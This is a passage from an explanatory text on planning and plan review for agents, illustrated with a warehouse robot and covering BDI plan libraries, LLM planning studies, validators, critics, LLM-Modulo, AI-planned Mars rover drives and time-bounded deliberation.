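3. It takes the first subgoal in the body and looks for a procedure that achieves it, continuing until it reaches something the robot can do directly.
4. It acts, then continues with the next subgoal. A new fact or request can make it turn to something else.

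In one scenario, a robot on a space station is fetching a wrench for an astronaut when it notices a warning light for a faulty jet. It deals with the fault first, because that has a higher priority, and then goes back for the wrench. Georgeff and Lansky report that the robot Flakey showed much of this behaviour, including the navigation and the handling of the malfunction.

PRS still did some planning. To reach a room, Flakey first used a map of corridors to work out a rough route, such as going to the end of the corridor, turning right and finding the third room on the left. The library contained the procedure for planning this route, and other procedures filled in the details as the robot moved. The warehouse robot could work the same way, with a small route planner inside its recipe for bringing a pallet.

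A library is a good choice when the same jobs recur, people already know how to do them, and the agent must respond quickly. But a recipe can suit the current situation and still lead to a dead end. For example, with aisle 4 closed and 30 units in the battery, the recipe for clearing a blocked aisle would apply, and so would the recipe for bringing each pallet afterwards. The robot would discover the problem only when it had 1 unit left.

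### Combining the two

CANPLAN2, a programming language for agents, lets the programmer ask for lookahead where such dead ends are likely. In *Goals in the Context of BDI Plan Failure and Planning*, Sardina and Padgham define its recipes as rules of the form *e : ψ ← P*. If event e occurs and the agent believes condition ψ, it may run program P. Normally the agent picks an applicable recipe and starts running it, and if the recipe gets stuck, the agent tries another for the same event.

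If the programmer writes *Plan(P)* instead of *P*, the agent takes a step only when it can find a complete way of carrying out P that begins with that step. It searches using the same recipes and action descriptions that it uses when acting. With *Plan*, the robot would not start cleaning aisle 3, because nothing it could do afterward would get it back to the charger. The planning goal fails at once, and the robot can turn to an alternative while it still has 30 units.

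The search covers only combinations of existing recipes, so it is smaller than a search through all possible actions. But if no recipe mentions aisle 4, the robot won't find a route through it.

CANPLAN2 also changes how an agent treats a means that stops working. Sardina and Padgham give the example of an agent that wants to quench her thirst, decides to buy a can of soda, and finds that the shop has sold out. In AgentSpeak, an older language, she might give up on quenching her thirst. In CANPLAN2's predecessors she might wait indefinitely for a delivery of soda. In CANPLAN2 she buys a bottle of water. The agent gives up a subgoal when she is stuck and has another way to achieve the goal it serves. If she has no other way, she keeps the subgoal and waits, which is sensible if the obstacle is temporary.

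The rule assumes that an applicable recipe has a reasonable chance of working. If a container is still leaking, the robot could mop aisle 3 over and over. The programmer can prevent this by adding a failure condition, such as "the battery is below 10 units", that makes the agent drop the goal.

Sardina and Padgham prove several properties of the language but report no experiments with it. They acknowledge that it does not repair planning goals after they fail and has no explicit account of plan monitoring. If someone spills something in aisle 4 after the robot has set off, *Plan* can establish that no complete continuation exists, but it can't repair the affected part of the plan.

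A planner can also add to the library. In Rens and Moodley's architecture, the agent stores each plan it generates, with the context in which it applies and the intentions it serves. The next time aisle 3 is wet, the robot could save computation by reusing the route it worked out today. The designer would have to decide when a stored plan is out of date, for instance after somebody moves the shelves. The version that Rens and Moodley tested in simulations did not include the library.

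### Acting before the plan is complete

A library agent such as PRS usually starts with a partial plan, which limits how much it has to reason in advance. A first-principles planner can limit this too by looking only a fixed number of steps ahead, acting, and planning again, as Rens and Moodley's agent does.

A partial plan can miss a problem that lies beyond its last step. With aisle 4 closed, the shortage of charge appears at the sixth action, the return after one cleaning and four pallets. A robot that looks six actions ahead sees the shortage and doesn't start cleaning, but one that looks only five ahead finds nothing wrong and starts. Partial plans therefore suit details the robot can safely settle later, such as where on the dock to put the third pallet. They are less suitable when an early action uses up something the robot will need at the end, though the designer can often avoid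 this problem by fixing the totals first and leaving only the details open.

| Choice | Preferable when | What the reviewer receives |
|---|---|---|
| Plan library | Jobs recur and the agent must act quickly | A recipe and its condition, with later steps often still open |
| First principles | Situations vary, mistakes are hard to undo, and there is time to search | A complete sequence of actions, to check against the model |
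| Library with lookahead | Recipes are good but can lead to dead ends | A complete way of carrying out the recipes, for the parts that use lookahead |
| Partial plan | Important information will arrive only during the job | The next few steps, and a list of what is still undecided |

If a plan is partial, the reviewer can approve only the steps it already contains. It has to review the plan again each time the agent fills a gap, and it needs estimates of how much time and charge the missing steps will use.

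### Language models as planners

A language model can produce a plan from a description in ordinary words, without a formal model or a library. This saves the designer a lot of work, but a plan that looks sensible may contain an impossible step. Such steps are often missing from reports of success, which record only whether the agent completed its task. In October 2026, Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues published a study in which they checked every action.

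They wrote 50 tasks in PDDL, a standard language for describing planning problems, and kept these versions hidden from the models. GPT-5 turned them into plain-English descriptions, which the researchers checked by hand. The tasks came from five domains, with ten tasks in each:

- In Blocksworld, a robot arm rearranges stacks of blocks.
- In Gripper, a robot with two grippers carries balls between rooms.
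- In Logistics, trucks and aeroplanes deliver packages.
- In LoadBalancing, the planner assigns internet traffic to servers with limited capacity.
- In Hospital, the planner finds beds for patients, some of whom need isolation.

The researchers created the last two domains, so the models are unlikely to have memorized solutions. Two tasks in each domain had no valid plan. The shortest valid plans for the other 40 ranged from 2 to 63 actions.

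The tests took two forms. Offline, the model received the whole description and had to return a complete plan or declare the task unsolvable. Online, it worked as an agent, using tools to read the rules, inspect the current state and carry out actions one at a time. A single inapplicable action ended the attempt.

The four models were GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini from OpenAI, and Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite from Google. Each model attempted all 50 tasks with each of six offline prompting strategies and three online agent architectures, for a total of 1,200 offline and 600 online episodes. The table gives each method's average success over the four models on the solvable tasks, and its average use of tokens, the pieces of text a model reads and writes.

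| Method | What it adds | Success | Tokens per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Nothing; one request for a plan | 35% | 1,500 |
| Chain-of-thought | Written reasoning before the plan | 48% | 4,300 |
| Plan-and-Solve | A sketch of subgoals before the plan | 45% | 2,900 |
| Step-Back | A list of constraints before the plan | 39% | 3,000 |
| Self-Refine | Repeated checks of names and format | 34% | 7,100 |
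| Tree of Thoughts | A search over partial plans, scored by the model | 28% | 32,300 |
| ReAct (online) | Reasoning before each tool call | 23% | 25,600 |
| Reflexion (online) | ReAct, plus lessons from badly formed calls | 21% | 28,700 |
| Critic (online) | ReAct, plus a second call that reviews each action | 19% | 45,100 |

The choice of model mattered more than the choice of method:

| Model | Direct | Best offline | ReAct | Critic |
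|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.5% | 77.5% (chain-of-thought) | 40.0% | 35.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 45.0% | 65.0% (Plan-and-Solve) | 32.5% | 32.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 25.0% | 25.0% (direct) | 12.5% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.5% | 27.5% (chain-of-thought) | 7.5% | 0.0% |

GPT-4o with chain-of-thought had the best offline result, 31 tasks out of 40. Its best online result was 16. None of the gains from prompting was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, though the gains may still be real. With only 40 tasks, two offline methods had to differ by at least 25 percentage points for the difference to be significant.

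### Impossible steps and impossible tasks

Most failures came from actions whose preconditions did not hold. Under each offline strategy, between 46% and 64% of plans for solvable tasks contained such an action. Plans that were executable but missed the goal were much rarer. Successful plans were usually as short as possible. These models were therefore fairly good at choosing actions that led towards the goal, but much worse at tracking which actions were possible at each step. In the warehouse, the typical error would be an otherwise sensible delivery plan that goes through the wet aisle.

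The online agents could have avoided many of these errors by inspecting the state first. They did so before only 7% of their actions, although their instructions advised them to check when unsure. In 58% of the episodes where an agent acted, it never inspected the state.

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues prove that the online tasks here need not be harder than the offline ones. An agent can read the complete task with four tool calls, make the same plan it would have made offline, and carry it out. The limit on tool calls was high enough for every successful offline plan. The agents did worse online because of how they worked, and the researchers suspect that they committed to single actions before they had a complete plan. Online agents are also at a disadvantage because one bad action ends the attempt, whereas a robot that only received an error message could try something else.

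The critic was a separate call to the same model, which approved or rejected each action before the agent took it. With the critic, impossible actions ended 66% of episodes on solvable tasks, compared with 67% for ReAct alone. Each rejection also used up a tool call, and 15% of the critic's episodes on these tasks ran out of calls, compared with 0.6% for ReAct. The critic used about 1.8 times as many tokens as ReAct and did not improve any model's success rate.

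The models recognized that a task was impossible in only 32 of 360 episodes, or about 9%, and 13 of those 32 involved the same Gripper task, in which the robot could never pick up a ball. With the critic, they recognized none. They declared a solvable task impossible in only 1 of 1,440 episodes. A plan from one of these models was therefore no evidence that the task had a solution. Such a model would probably have produced a delivery plan even with aisle 4 closed.

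All four models date from 2024 or early 2025 and are several generations behind the strongest models of late 2026. The researchers deliberately avoided models trained for long reasoning because the prompting strategies were designed for models without it. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how a current model would score. Earlier work cited in the study found marked improvements with reasoning models, although o1-preview, an early one from 2024, recognized only 27% of unsolvable Blocksworld tasks. Some of the study's lessons depend less on the strength of the model. For example, even a very capable critic can't take a spill into account if the report of it is missing from the text it reads.

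### A planner made of modules

The Modular Agentic Planner (MAP), whose six modules appeared earlier, got much better results from a similar kind of checking. The preprint *Improving Planning with Large Language Models* (Mondal, Webb and Momennejad, 2023) described MAP, and *Nature Communications* published a version in 2025 as *A brain-inspired agentic architecture to improve planning with LLMs*. The figures here come from the preprint, which mainly used GPT-4.

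MAP builds a complete plan before anything acts on it. Each module is a separate call to a language model with its own instructions and usually two or three worked examples. In the full version, the planner works like this:

1. The decomposer chooses an intermediate goal on the way to the final one.
2. The actor proposes two possible actions.
3. The monitor checks each action against the rules of the task. If an action breaks a rule, the monitor explains why and the actor tries again.
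4. The predictor works out the state that each permitted action would produce. The planner repeats the proposing and checking from there, looking two actions ahead.
5. The evaluator estimates how many steps would remain in each case, and the planner adds the most promising first action to the plan.
6. The orchestrator checks whether the plan has reached the current goal. If not, the cycle starts again from the actor.

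Mondal and colleagues tested MAP on a text version of Tower of Hanoi. With three discs, MAP solved 74% of the problems, compared with 11% for GPT-4 alone, 46% for GPT-4 with worked examples and 6% for Tree of Thoughts. With four discs, which none of the examples covered, MAP solved 24% and no other method solved more than 5%. MAP also did better on PlanBench, a set of standard planning problems, where it solved 24% of the Logistics tasks and chain-of-thought solved 17%. In a task where the rewards for reaching different rooms changed, MAP did slightly worse than GPT-4 with worked examples, solving 48% compared with 54%.

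The researchers removed the modules one at a time to find out which mattered. Success on the three-disc problems fell from 74% to 50% without the decomposer, to 32% without the search through future states, and to 27% without the monitor. Without the monitor, 31% of moves were illegal, while the other versions made no illegal moves.

The researchers examined the six failures in one run and found no mistakes by the monitor, predictor or orchestrator. The errors came from choosing a poor intermediate goal, proposing unhelpful moves or misjudging which move was best. Checking whether a move was legal was evidently easier for GPT-4 than finding a good one.

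The whole process used about 43 calls and 52,000 tokens per three-disc problem. Looking only one action ahead reduced token use to about 35,000, but the success rate fell from 72% to 55% in that comparison. Looking three actions ahead used about 94,000 tokens and brought no improvement.

Two details make MAP less suitable for a robot as it stands. If the monitor has rejected every proposal after ten rounds, the planner uses the actor's last proposal anyway. The planner also cannot report that a task is impossible, and returns the unfinished plan when it reaches the maximum length. A designer could change both by letting the planner stop and report failure.

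### Why one checker helped and the other did not

MAP's monitor and the critic in the October study both used a language model to check single actions, yet removing the monitor ruined MAP's results, while adding the critic did not help. The most likely explanation is that they had different information. The monitor received the current state, the rules and examples that applied each rule in turn. The critic received the agent's history of tool calls and a general instruction to judge whether an action was safe and valid. The critic could not inspect the state, so if the agent had not done so recently, the critic had no up-to-date state to check the action against.

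Worked examples probably account for much of the rest, since the October study gave its models none. When Mondal and colleagues ran MAP without examples on Mystery Blocksworld, a version of the blocks problem with disguised names, its success rate fell from 27.4% to 8.2%. That is far above the 0.2% for GPT-4 on its own, but close to the 7.8% for GPT-4 with examples and no modules. On Tower of Hanoi, the decomposer also received an explicit strategy for the puzzle. Giving the other methods the same strategy raised their best score only to 50%, so the strategy can't explain the whole difference.

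The two studies also differ in that MAP plans offline, whereas the critic worked online. The only offline method with a checker in the October study was Self-Refine, which the researchers limited to faults such as unknown names and incorrect formatting. They never tested an offline checker that applied the rules of the task, so their results do not contradict MAP's. Both studies found Tree of Thoughts worse than simpler methods. Searching ahead seems to help little if many of the steps searched are impossible, which would also explain why MAP needed both its search and its monitor.

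Researchers could test this directly by running MAP's monitor on the October tasks twice, once with the current state and the rules and once with only the agent's history. Until someone does, the explanation that the different information is responsible remains a well-supported guess.

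## Reviewing a plan before acting

At 14:02 the robot has not yet set off. Its plan from 14:00 still runs through aisle 3, so something has to check the plan before the robot carries it out. A reviewer has three questions to answer:

- Will the plan work? Every action must be possible when the robot reaches it, and the last one must leave the goal achieved.
- Does it serve the adopted goal? If the program states the goal as "four pallets at the dock", a plan that brings the four nearest pallets fits the description, even though the customer ordered four others.
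- Are its side effects acceptable? Aisle 4 may be dry, but if staff are picking orders there by hand, the robot will make them step aside eight times, on four trips out and four trips back.

A program can determine whether a plan will work if somebody has written down the starting state and what each action requires and does. Judging goals and side effects takes knowledge of what people want, much of which is not in any model. Rules can cover some of it, as they do for actions in GRACE's Guard, but a reviewer that is very good at finding impossible steps may still approve a plan that nobody would want.

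### A validator steps through the plan

A validator is a program that checks a plan step by step against an explicit model of the task. Howey, Long and Fox published VAL, a widely used validator for plans written in PDDL, in 2004. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) describes the procedure as following the actions in order, checking that no precondition fails, and then checking that the final state satisfies the goal.

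With the robot's state at 14:02, the validator gets no further than the first action:

```
state: 14:02, battery 30, aisle 3 wet, aisle 4 dry

1. bring(pallet 1, aisle 3)
     pallet 1 in storage?   yes
     aisle 3 dry?           no
   stop: the plan is invalid at action 1
```

The planner replaces aisle 3 with aisle 4, and the validator starts again:

| Action | Starts at | Battery before | Battery after |
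|---|---|---|---|
| bring(pallet 1, aisle 4) | 14:02 | 30 | 24 |
| bring(pallet 2, aisle 4) | 14:12 | 24 | 18 |
| bring(pallet 3, aisle 4) | 14:22 | 18 | 12 |
| bring(pallet 4, aisle 4) | 14:32 | 12 | 6 |
| return | 14:42 | 6 | 2 |

All the preconditions hold, and the plan ends with four pallets at the dock and the robot at the charger, so the validator approves it.

A validator is sound if it never approves a plan that is invalid in its model. This guarantee is strong but covers only the model. If the spill report had reached the planner and not the validator, the validator would have approved the route through aisle 3. If the pallets are heavy and each trip takes 6.6 units of charge instead of 6, the job needs 30.4 units and the robot will stop just short of the charger, although the table shows 2 units to spare. The validator would also approve a plan for the four wrong pallets. An approval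 can also become outdated if the world changes after the check.

### Critics that repair the plan

VAL examines a finished plan. Some planners of the 1970s instead reviewed each plan while building it and corrected the faults they found.

HACKER, a program that Gerald Sussman wrote at MIT, treated a plan as a computer program with bugs in it. It worked in a simulated world of blocks and a hand that could lift one block at a time, and only if nothing was on top of it. HACKER began by assuming that it could achieve its subgoals in any order. This assumption is often false, but it avoids a very large search. Cohen (1982), in *Planning and Problem Solving*, points out that ten subgoals have more than three million possible orders.

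Sussman (1973), in *Progress Report -- Teaching of Procedures*, describes how HACKER plans a tower with A on B and B on C. It first puts A on B and marks that result as "protected". To move B onto C, it must then take A off, and the attempt produces a "protection violation" error message. HACKER traces the error to the order of the two subgoals and swaps them, which gives a correct plan.

Reordering does not always work. In an example Cohen discusses, the goal is the same tower, but C starts on top of A. Whichever subgoal HACKER achieves first, achieving the other undoes it. HACKER ends up with a five-move plan that puts B on C, takes B off, takes C off A, puts B back on C and puts A on top. Three moves would have been enough (C off A, B on C, A on B). That plan clears A, which is part of the work of putting A on B, before it puts B on C, but HACKER could rearrange only whole subgoals.

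NOAH, a planner by Earl Sacerdoti, avoided many of these errors by not choosing an order too soon. Sacerdoti (1975), in *The Nonlinear Nature of Plans*, represents a plan as a partial ordering, in which some steps have a fixed order and others do not. NOAH fills in the plan one level of detail at a time. After each level, small programs called critics examine it. Cohen describes three of them:

- One looks for steps that would destroy something another step needs, and puts the steps in an order that avoids the conflict.
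- One removes a step that appears twice when once is enough.
- One replaces a placeholder, such as "some free surface", with a particular object when the choice becomes clear.

NOAH finds conflicts by keeping a table of every fact that more than one step makes true or false. Suppose a similar planner has left the robot's four deliveries and its return to the charger unordered. Each delivery takes the robot away from the charger and the return brings it back, so "robot at charger" appears in the table several times, and the critic puts the return last.

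Such critics are good at catching interactions between steps early, while a repair is still easy. In Cohen's household example, which is close to the robot's problem, washing a floor prevents anyone from walking across it until it is dry. A critic can use that fact only if somebody has included it among the effects of washing. Each of NOAH's critics also handled only one kind of conflict, usually with only one kind of repair, and NOAH had little ability to back up and try something else if the repair failed. A critic that changes a plan is doing part of the planner's job, so the changed plan needs checking too. HACKER tested its patched programs in the same way as its original ones.

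### Language models as their own reviewers

A language model can write a plan and then, in a separate request, criticize it. In 2023 many researchers expected this to work well, because checking an answer is often easier than finding one. Stechly and colleagues tested this with GPT-4 on four kinds of problem whose answers a simple program could check. In Game of 24, the model combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. In graph colouring, it colours the points of a network so that no two connected points match. The other two were Blocksworld and its disguised version, Mystery Blocksworld.

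In the self-critique condition, GPT-4 proposed an answer and then judged it. If it judged the answer wrong, it received its own criticism and tried again, for up to 15 rounds. In other conditions a sound verifier judged the answers, and its feedback either stated only that an answer was wrong or also identified the first error. In the last condition the model received no feedback, and the researchers repeated the original question until the verifier accepted an answer or 15 attempts had failed. The table gives the percentage of 100 problems solved.

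| Problem | One attempt | Self-critique | Verifier says only "wrong" | Verifier names first error | Repeated question, 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 38% | 28% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 37% | 40% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 87% | 68% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 8% | 9% |

Self-critique made the results worse on three of the four problems, mainly because GPT-4 rejected correct answers. In a separate test of its judgments, it rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings and 100 of 103 correct plans for Mystery Blocksworld. A model that rejects a correct answer keeps trying and runs out of rounds with a worse one. GPT-4's criticisms also cited connections that did not exist in the graph colouring problems, and were often wrong about whether an action's preconditions held in the planning problems.

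Blocksworld was the exception. GPT-4 accepted about 19% of the invalid plans there and rejected about 15% of the valid ones. (The reported overall accuracy of these judgments, 72%, is lower than those error rates imply, so one of the figures may be wrong.) Self-critique raised GPT-4's success from 40% to 55%, but a sound verifier still did much better.

Stechly and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement comes from having enough guesses and a sound verifier, and that the content of the feedback matters little. This fits three of the problem types, where repeating the question worked about as well as explaining the error. It fits Blocksworld less well. There, the model solved 87% of the problems when told the first error, 60% when told only that its answer was wrong, and 72% when given 25 attempts without feedback. So it is probably worth having a plan validator name the action that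 failed, as it did for the robot's route through aisle 3.

GPT-4 dates from 2023, and current models are far better at both planning and checking, so these percentages are out of date. The experiment still shows that a model's skill at finding correct answers can differ from its skill at recognizing them, so designers have to measure both.

### LLM-Modulo

The same research group proposed a design that relies on a language model for ideas and on other programs for judgment. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, describe a loop of generating and testing:

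1. The language model reads the problem and proposes a plan.
2. Translators, which may also be language models, convert the plan into the format that each critic needs, such as a list of actions or a timeline.
3. Hard critics check whether the plan is correct, including its timing and its use of resources. VAL can serve as one. Soft critics judge such things as style and users' preferences, and these may be language models.
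4. If all the hard critics approve, the plan goes to the user or to the program that will carry it out.
5. If not, a controller combines the objections into a new prompt, and the language model tries again.

With VAL as the critic and up to 15 rounds, this approach solved 82% of problems in Blocksworld and 70% in Logistics, but only about 10% in Mystery Blocksworld. On a set of travel-planning problems, the best earlier methods with GPT-3.5 Turbo had succeeded only 0.7% of the time. Ten rounds with automatic critics raised success about sixfold, which from 0.7% would still be only about 4%. Even with sound critics to reject bad plans, the approach fails if the language model never generates a good one.

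Kambhampati and colleagues concede that a conventional planner can use far less computation on problems it can solve. They recommend LLM-Modulo for the many real problems that do not fit any one planner's language. Several critics are also easier to combine than several planners. In NASA's mission planning, for instance, each human or automated specialist certifies only that they have no objection from their own point of view.

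A soft critic might flag that the robot will make the staff in aisle 4 step aside eight times, but the plan can still be accepted if it passes the hard critics. A designer who wants a side effect to block a plan has to write a hard critic for that side effect.

Soft critics are also difficult to evaluate. Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, remarks that where nobody can write a sound verifier, people can more easily mistake a language model for as reasonable a critic as any. Essays have no equivalent of VAL to expose the model's bad criticisms, and much the same is true of judging whether a robot's route is considerate.

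A language model can also help write the hard critics. In the travel-planning work, it listed the kinds of critic needed, with light human supervision, and wrote the code for several of them. This saves a lot of effort, but the planner and the critic can then miss the same problem. If the model leaves "aisle dry" out of the description of *bring* and also ignores the wet floor when it plans, VAL will approve the route through the spill. Kambhampati and colleagues therefore have a human expert correct the description of the actions once for each kind of task.

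They keep people out of the loop itself. Repeated prompting would take too much of a person's time and risk the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's unconscious cues. Someone who knows the right plan can unknowingly steer a model towards it, then credit the model with finding it.

The 2024 proposal suggested that plans approved by sound critics would make good training data. *Governance Records as Supervision* (2026) puts this into practice by keeping the plans that VAL accepts, training a specialist model on them and testing it on new cases. Its results on feedback were less encouraging, because giving a model specific error messages during planning only sometimes fixed a nearly correct plan.

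### Simulation, and two drives on Mars

A simulator carries out the plan in a virtual copy of the world. Kambhampati and colleagues count simulators as another kind of critic, and note that somebody has to write them. A simulator that accounted for the pallets' weight would show the robot running out of charge on its way back. The validator missed this because its model allowed exactly 6 units per trip. Simulation works well for physical effects that build up gradually or are hard to express as preconditions. It can't reveal anything its developers left out of the virtual copy, and a single run shows only one way events could go.

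NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) used simulation and other checks when it let a language model plan two drives for the Mars rover Perseverance. The rover drove 210 metres on 8 December 2025 and 246 metres two days later, according to NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). Operators cannot steer it live because a signal takes about twenty minutes to reach Mars. They send a route as a series of waypoints, which human planners normally choose and which are no more than 100 metres apart, and see the result afterwards. A mistake can end a mission, and in 2009 an earlier rover, Spirit, drove into a sand trap and never moved again.

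For these two drives, Anthropic's model Claude chose the waypoints using orbital images and ground slope data, and wrote the commands in the rover's own programming language. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* describes three checks on the plans. First, Claude criticized and revised its own waypoints. The engineers then ran the commands through a simulation that modelled more than 500,000 variables, to check the rover's projected positions and predict hazards. JPL also used this simulation, which it calls a "digital twin", to make sure the commands would work with the rover's flight software. Finally, the engineers reviewed the routes themselves.

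The engineers made only minor changes. For example, they divided the route more finely in a narrow corridor with sand ripples on both sides, because images from the ground showed the ripples more clearly than images from orbit. Claude had not seen the ground-level images, so the human review added something that self-criticism could not have. MAP's monitor probably also owed much of its success to having different information.

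The two accounts do not report whether the simulation rejected anything or what Claude's self-criticism changed, so it is hard to tell how much each check contributed. Two successful drives are also too few to show how often such plans would fail. The engineers estimated that using Claude would halve route-planning time. Ten months later, however, NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026) still said that rover planners on Earth choose the waypoints and the rover's AutoNav system finds its own way between them, so the AI-planned drives may have remained an exception.

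### What a second reviewer adds

JPL used several checks in a row. How much this helps depends on whether the checks miss the same things.

Suppose a planner produces 1,000 plans, of which 100 are bad. A reviewer catches 80% of the bad plans and wrongly rejects 5% of the good ones, so 20 bad plans and 855 good ones pass. A second reviewer with the same error rates checks those 875 plans. If its mistakes are independent of the first reviewer's, it misses 20% of the 20 bad plans, so 4 pass both reviews.

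Now suppose 10 of the 20 have flaws that neither reviewer can detect. The second reviewer misses those 10 and 2 of the others, so 12 bad plans remain.

| Review | Bad plans that pass | Good plans that pass | Bad plans among those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| One reviewer | 20 | 855 | 2.3% |
| Two, independent | 4 | about 812 | 0.5% |
| Two, with a shared blind spot | 12 | about 812 | 1.5% |

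The shared blind spot triples the number of bad plans that get through, but the two reviewers together reject about 88 good plans with or without it.

Two copies of a language model may share blind spots because they had the same training, and a validator and a planner may miss the same error because they read the same out-of-date record of the warehouse. A designer choosing a second reviewer should therefore consider what information or training it would have that the first lacks before considering how accurate it is. The alignment researcher Seth Herd's proposal for an independent review of a language-model agent's plans has the same problem if the reviewer is another copy of the planner.

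The quality of the planner matters at least as much. GPT-4 got 60% of its Blocksworld plans wrong on the first attempt. At that rate, 600 of the 1,000 plans would be bad, and the same single reviewer would approve 120 bad plans and 380 good ones, so almost a quarter of the approved plans would be bad. A second, independent reviewer would reduce this to about 6%, which is still worse than one reviewer achieves with the better planner.

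### Rejection loops and lenient reviewers

The calculation assumes that the planner stops after a rejection. In practice it usually tries again, which is safe with a sound validator but risky with a reviewer that makes mistakes. Suppose aisle 4 is closed, so the robot's task has no valid plan, but the planner keeps proposing plans. If the reviewer independently approves each one with a probability of 20%, the chance that it approves at least one of n plans is 1 − 0.8ⁿ. That is 20% for one plan, 67% for five and 89% for ten.

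This assumes that the reviewer's mistakes are independent from one attempt to the next. If the reviewer always catches the same faults, resubmitting an identical plan gains nothing. But a planner that fixes only the faults the reviewer mentions may produce a plan whose remaining faults are all ones the reviewer cannot detect.

A reviewer that is too strict causes different problems. GPT-4 rejected its own correct answers until it ran out of rounds, and the critic in the October 2026 study used up tool calls without raising success. At 14:02, the robot has only 18 spare minutes left for planning and review. MAP falls back on the last rejected proposal, so it ignores the review in exactly the cases where the reviewer has objected most. It is safer to stop after a few attempts and pass the task to a person, along with the objections. If all the objections concern the same precondition, the person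 can quickly see whether the task is impossible or the reviewer is wrong.

A plan reviewer can have a good overall score and still be too strict or too lenient. In Stechly and colleagues' test, GPT-4 judged 80% of the Mystery Blocksworld plans correctly, but most of those plans were wrong, so a program that rejected every plan would have scored 79%. In graph colouring, GPT-4 scored 72%, and rejecting everything would have scored 76%. A designer needs to know both the share of bad plans the reviewer accepts and the share of good plans it rejects, and can measure both by testing it on plans whose quality is already known.

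Leniency is the more dangerous fault when a plan could do serious damage. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues cite evidence that language models used as judges tend to be lenient and respond to how a question is framed. A planner's explanation of why its plan is safe is a kind of framing, so it may help to show the reviewer the plan, the current state and the rules, but not the explanation. This would also make it harder for a planner's error about the aisle to reach the reviewer.

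### People who approve by habit

People can notice that following the plan would bring the wrong pallets, or remember that a school group is visiting aisle 4 this afternoon. They are worse at repeatedly adding up battery units, and they get used to plans being fine.

In the example above, one reviewer has already removed most of the bad plans. A person who checks the remaining 875 finds, on average, one bad plan in every 44. At 30 seconds each, the job takes more than seven hours. The person could easily start approving plans after a glance, particularly if the screen shows that a validator has passed them. If the person approves everything, all 20 bad plans get through, each with two recorded approvals.

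The approval rate is a poor way to detect a reviewer who has stopped reading the plans. A careful reviewer who caught 80% of the bad plans and rejected 5% of the good ones would approve about 816 of the 875, or 93%. One who had stopped reading would approve 100%, and over a short period the two would be hard to tell apart. A better test is to mix in some plans with known faults, with safeguards to ensure they can never reach the robot. If there are 50 of them, the careful reviewer should catch about 40 and the one who has stopped reading will catch none.

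JPL's engineers were in a much better position to pay attention. They had two routes to review, an expensive rover at stake, and images the planner did not have. A warehouse that sends every plan to a person cannot reproduce those conditions, but it can send fewer plans and ask more specific questions. The validator can check the battery and the deadline for the route through aisle 4, so the person only has to decide whether the robot may pass the staff there eight times before 14:42.

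## Deciding how long to deliberate

At 14:02 the warehouse robot has a route through aisle 4 that passes the validator's checks. If it sets off at once, the last pallet will reach the dock at 14:42. It could use some of its 18 spare minutes to look for a quicker route. Ideally it would stop searching once further search is likely to take more time than it saves.

The robot can't find that ideal length by reasoning about it, because the reasoning takes time as well. Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, describes the difficulty as a series of decision problems. The robot's first problem is which route to take. The second adds the option of thinking about the routes first, by one method or another. The third adds the option of thinking about which method to use, and the series has no obvious end. Thorstad observes that each problem takes much more effort to solve than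 the one before, while the benefits soon shrink. Some theorists have tried to prove that the series reaches a limit after infinitely many steps, but Thorstad doubts that such a limit has much to do with the problems real agents face.

Russell and Subramanian (1995) similarly argue in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* that, for computers, finding the best combination of computation and action for each decision is often harder than making the decision. A practical design therefore has to limit how much the agent deliberates about deliberating. The designer can measure in advance how a planner's answers improve with time, give the agent a quick estimate of the value of further thinking, or compare whole programs and install the best one.

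### Anytime algorithms

Some planners, such as breadth-first search, produce no plan until they finish. In *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*, Dean and Boddy (1988) proposed using what they named anytime algorithms, which can return an answer whenever they are interrupted and tend to return a better one the longer they run. The agent must also be able to pause and resume them with little overhead. In one of their examples, a robot has to classify objects on a conveyor belt before they reach the end. The longer it studies an image, the more likely it is to be right, but the time available varies with the speed of the belt and the number of objects.

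A performance profile gives the expected quality of an algorithm's answer as a function of its running time. The designer obtains it by running the algorithm on many sample problems. Suppose that on another day the robot has to collect parcels from twelve shelves, and its route planner has this profile:

| Minutes of planning | Expected minutes of collecting | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 |
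| 1 | 52 | 53 |
| 2 | 47 | 49 |
| 3 | 45 | 48 |
| 4 | 44.5 | 48.5 |

The robot should plan for three minutes, because a fourth would shorten the trip by only half a minute. In general, if r(t) is the time needed to act after t minutes of planning, the agent should minimize t + r(t). Dean and Boddy show that it should stop planning once r′(t) rises above −1, when another minute of planning would save less than a minute of acting.

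Several problems often have to share one processor. Dean and Boddy call dividing time among them deliberation scheduling. If every profile shows diminishing returns, the scheduler can work backwards from the last deadline and give each slice of time to the problem that would gain most from it, skipping problems whose deadlines fall before that slice. With small enough slices, the result comes as close to the best possible schedule as the designer likes.

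*Solving Time-Dependent Planning Problems* (Boddy and Dean, 1989) tested the idea on a simulated robot courier in a grid where obstacles filled a fifth of the squares. The courier could spend time improving the order of its deliveries or planning the path from one address to the next. A trip took about three times as long as the distance alone required when the courier found its way around obstacles without a planned path, but only about 1.07 times as long with a complete one. The courier could also plan later paths while travelling along earlier ones. When planning brought very little benefit, the best schedule was to plan only the last path, and only while already travelling.

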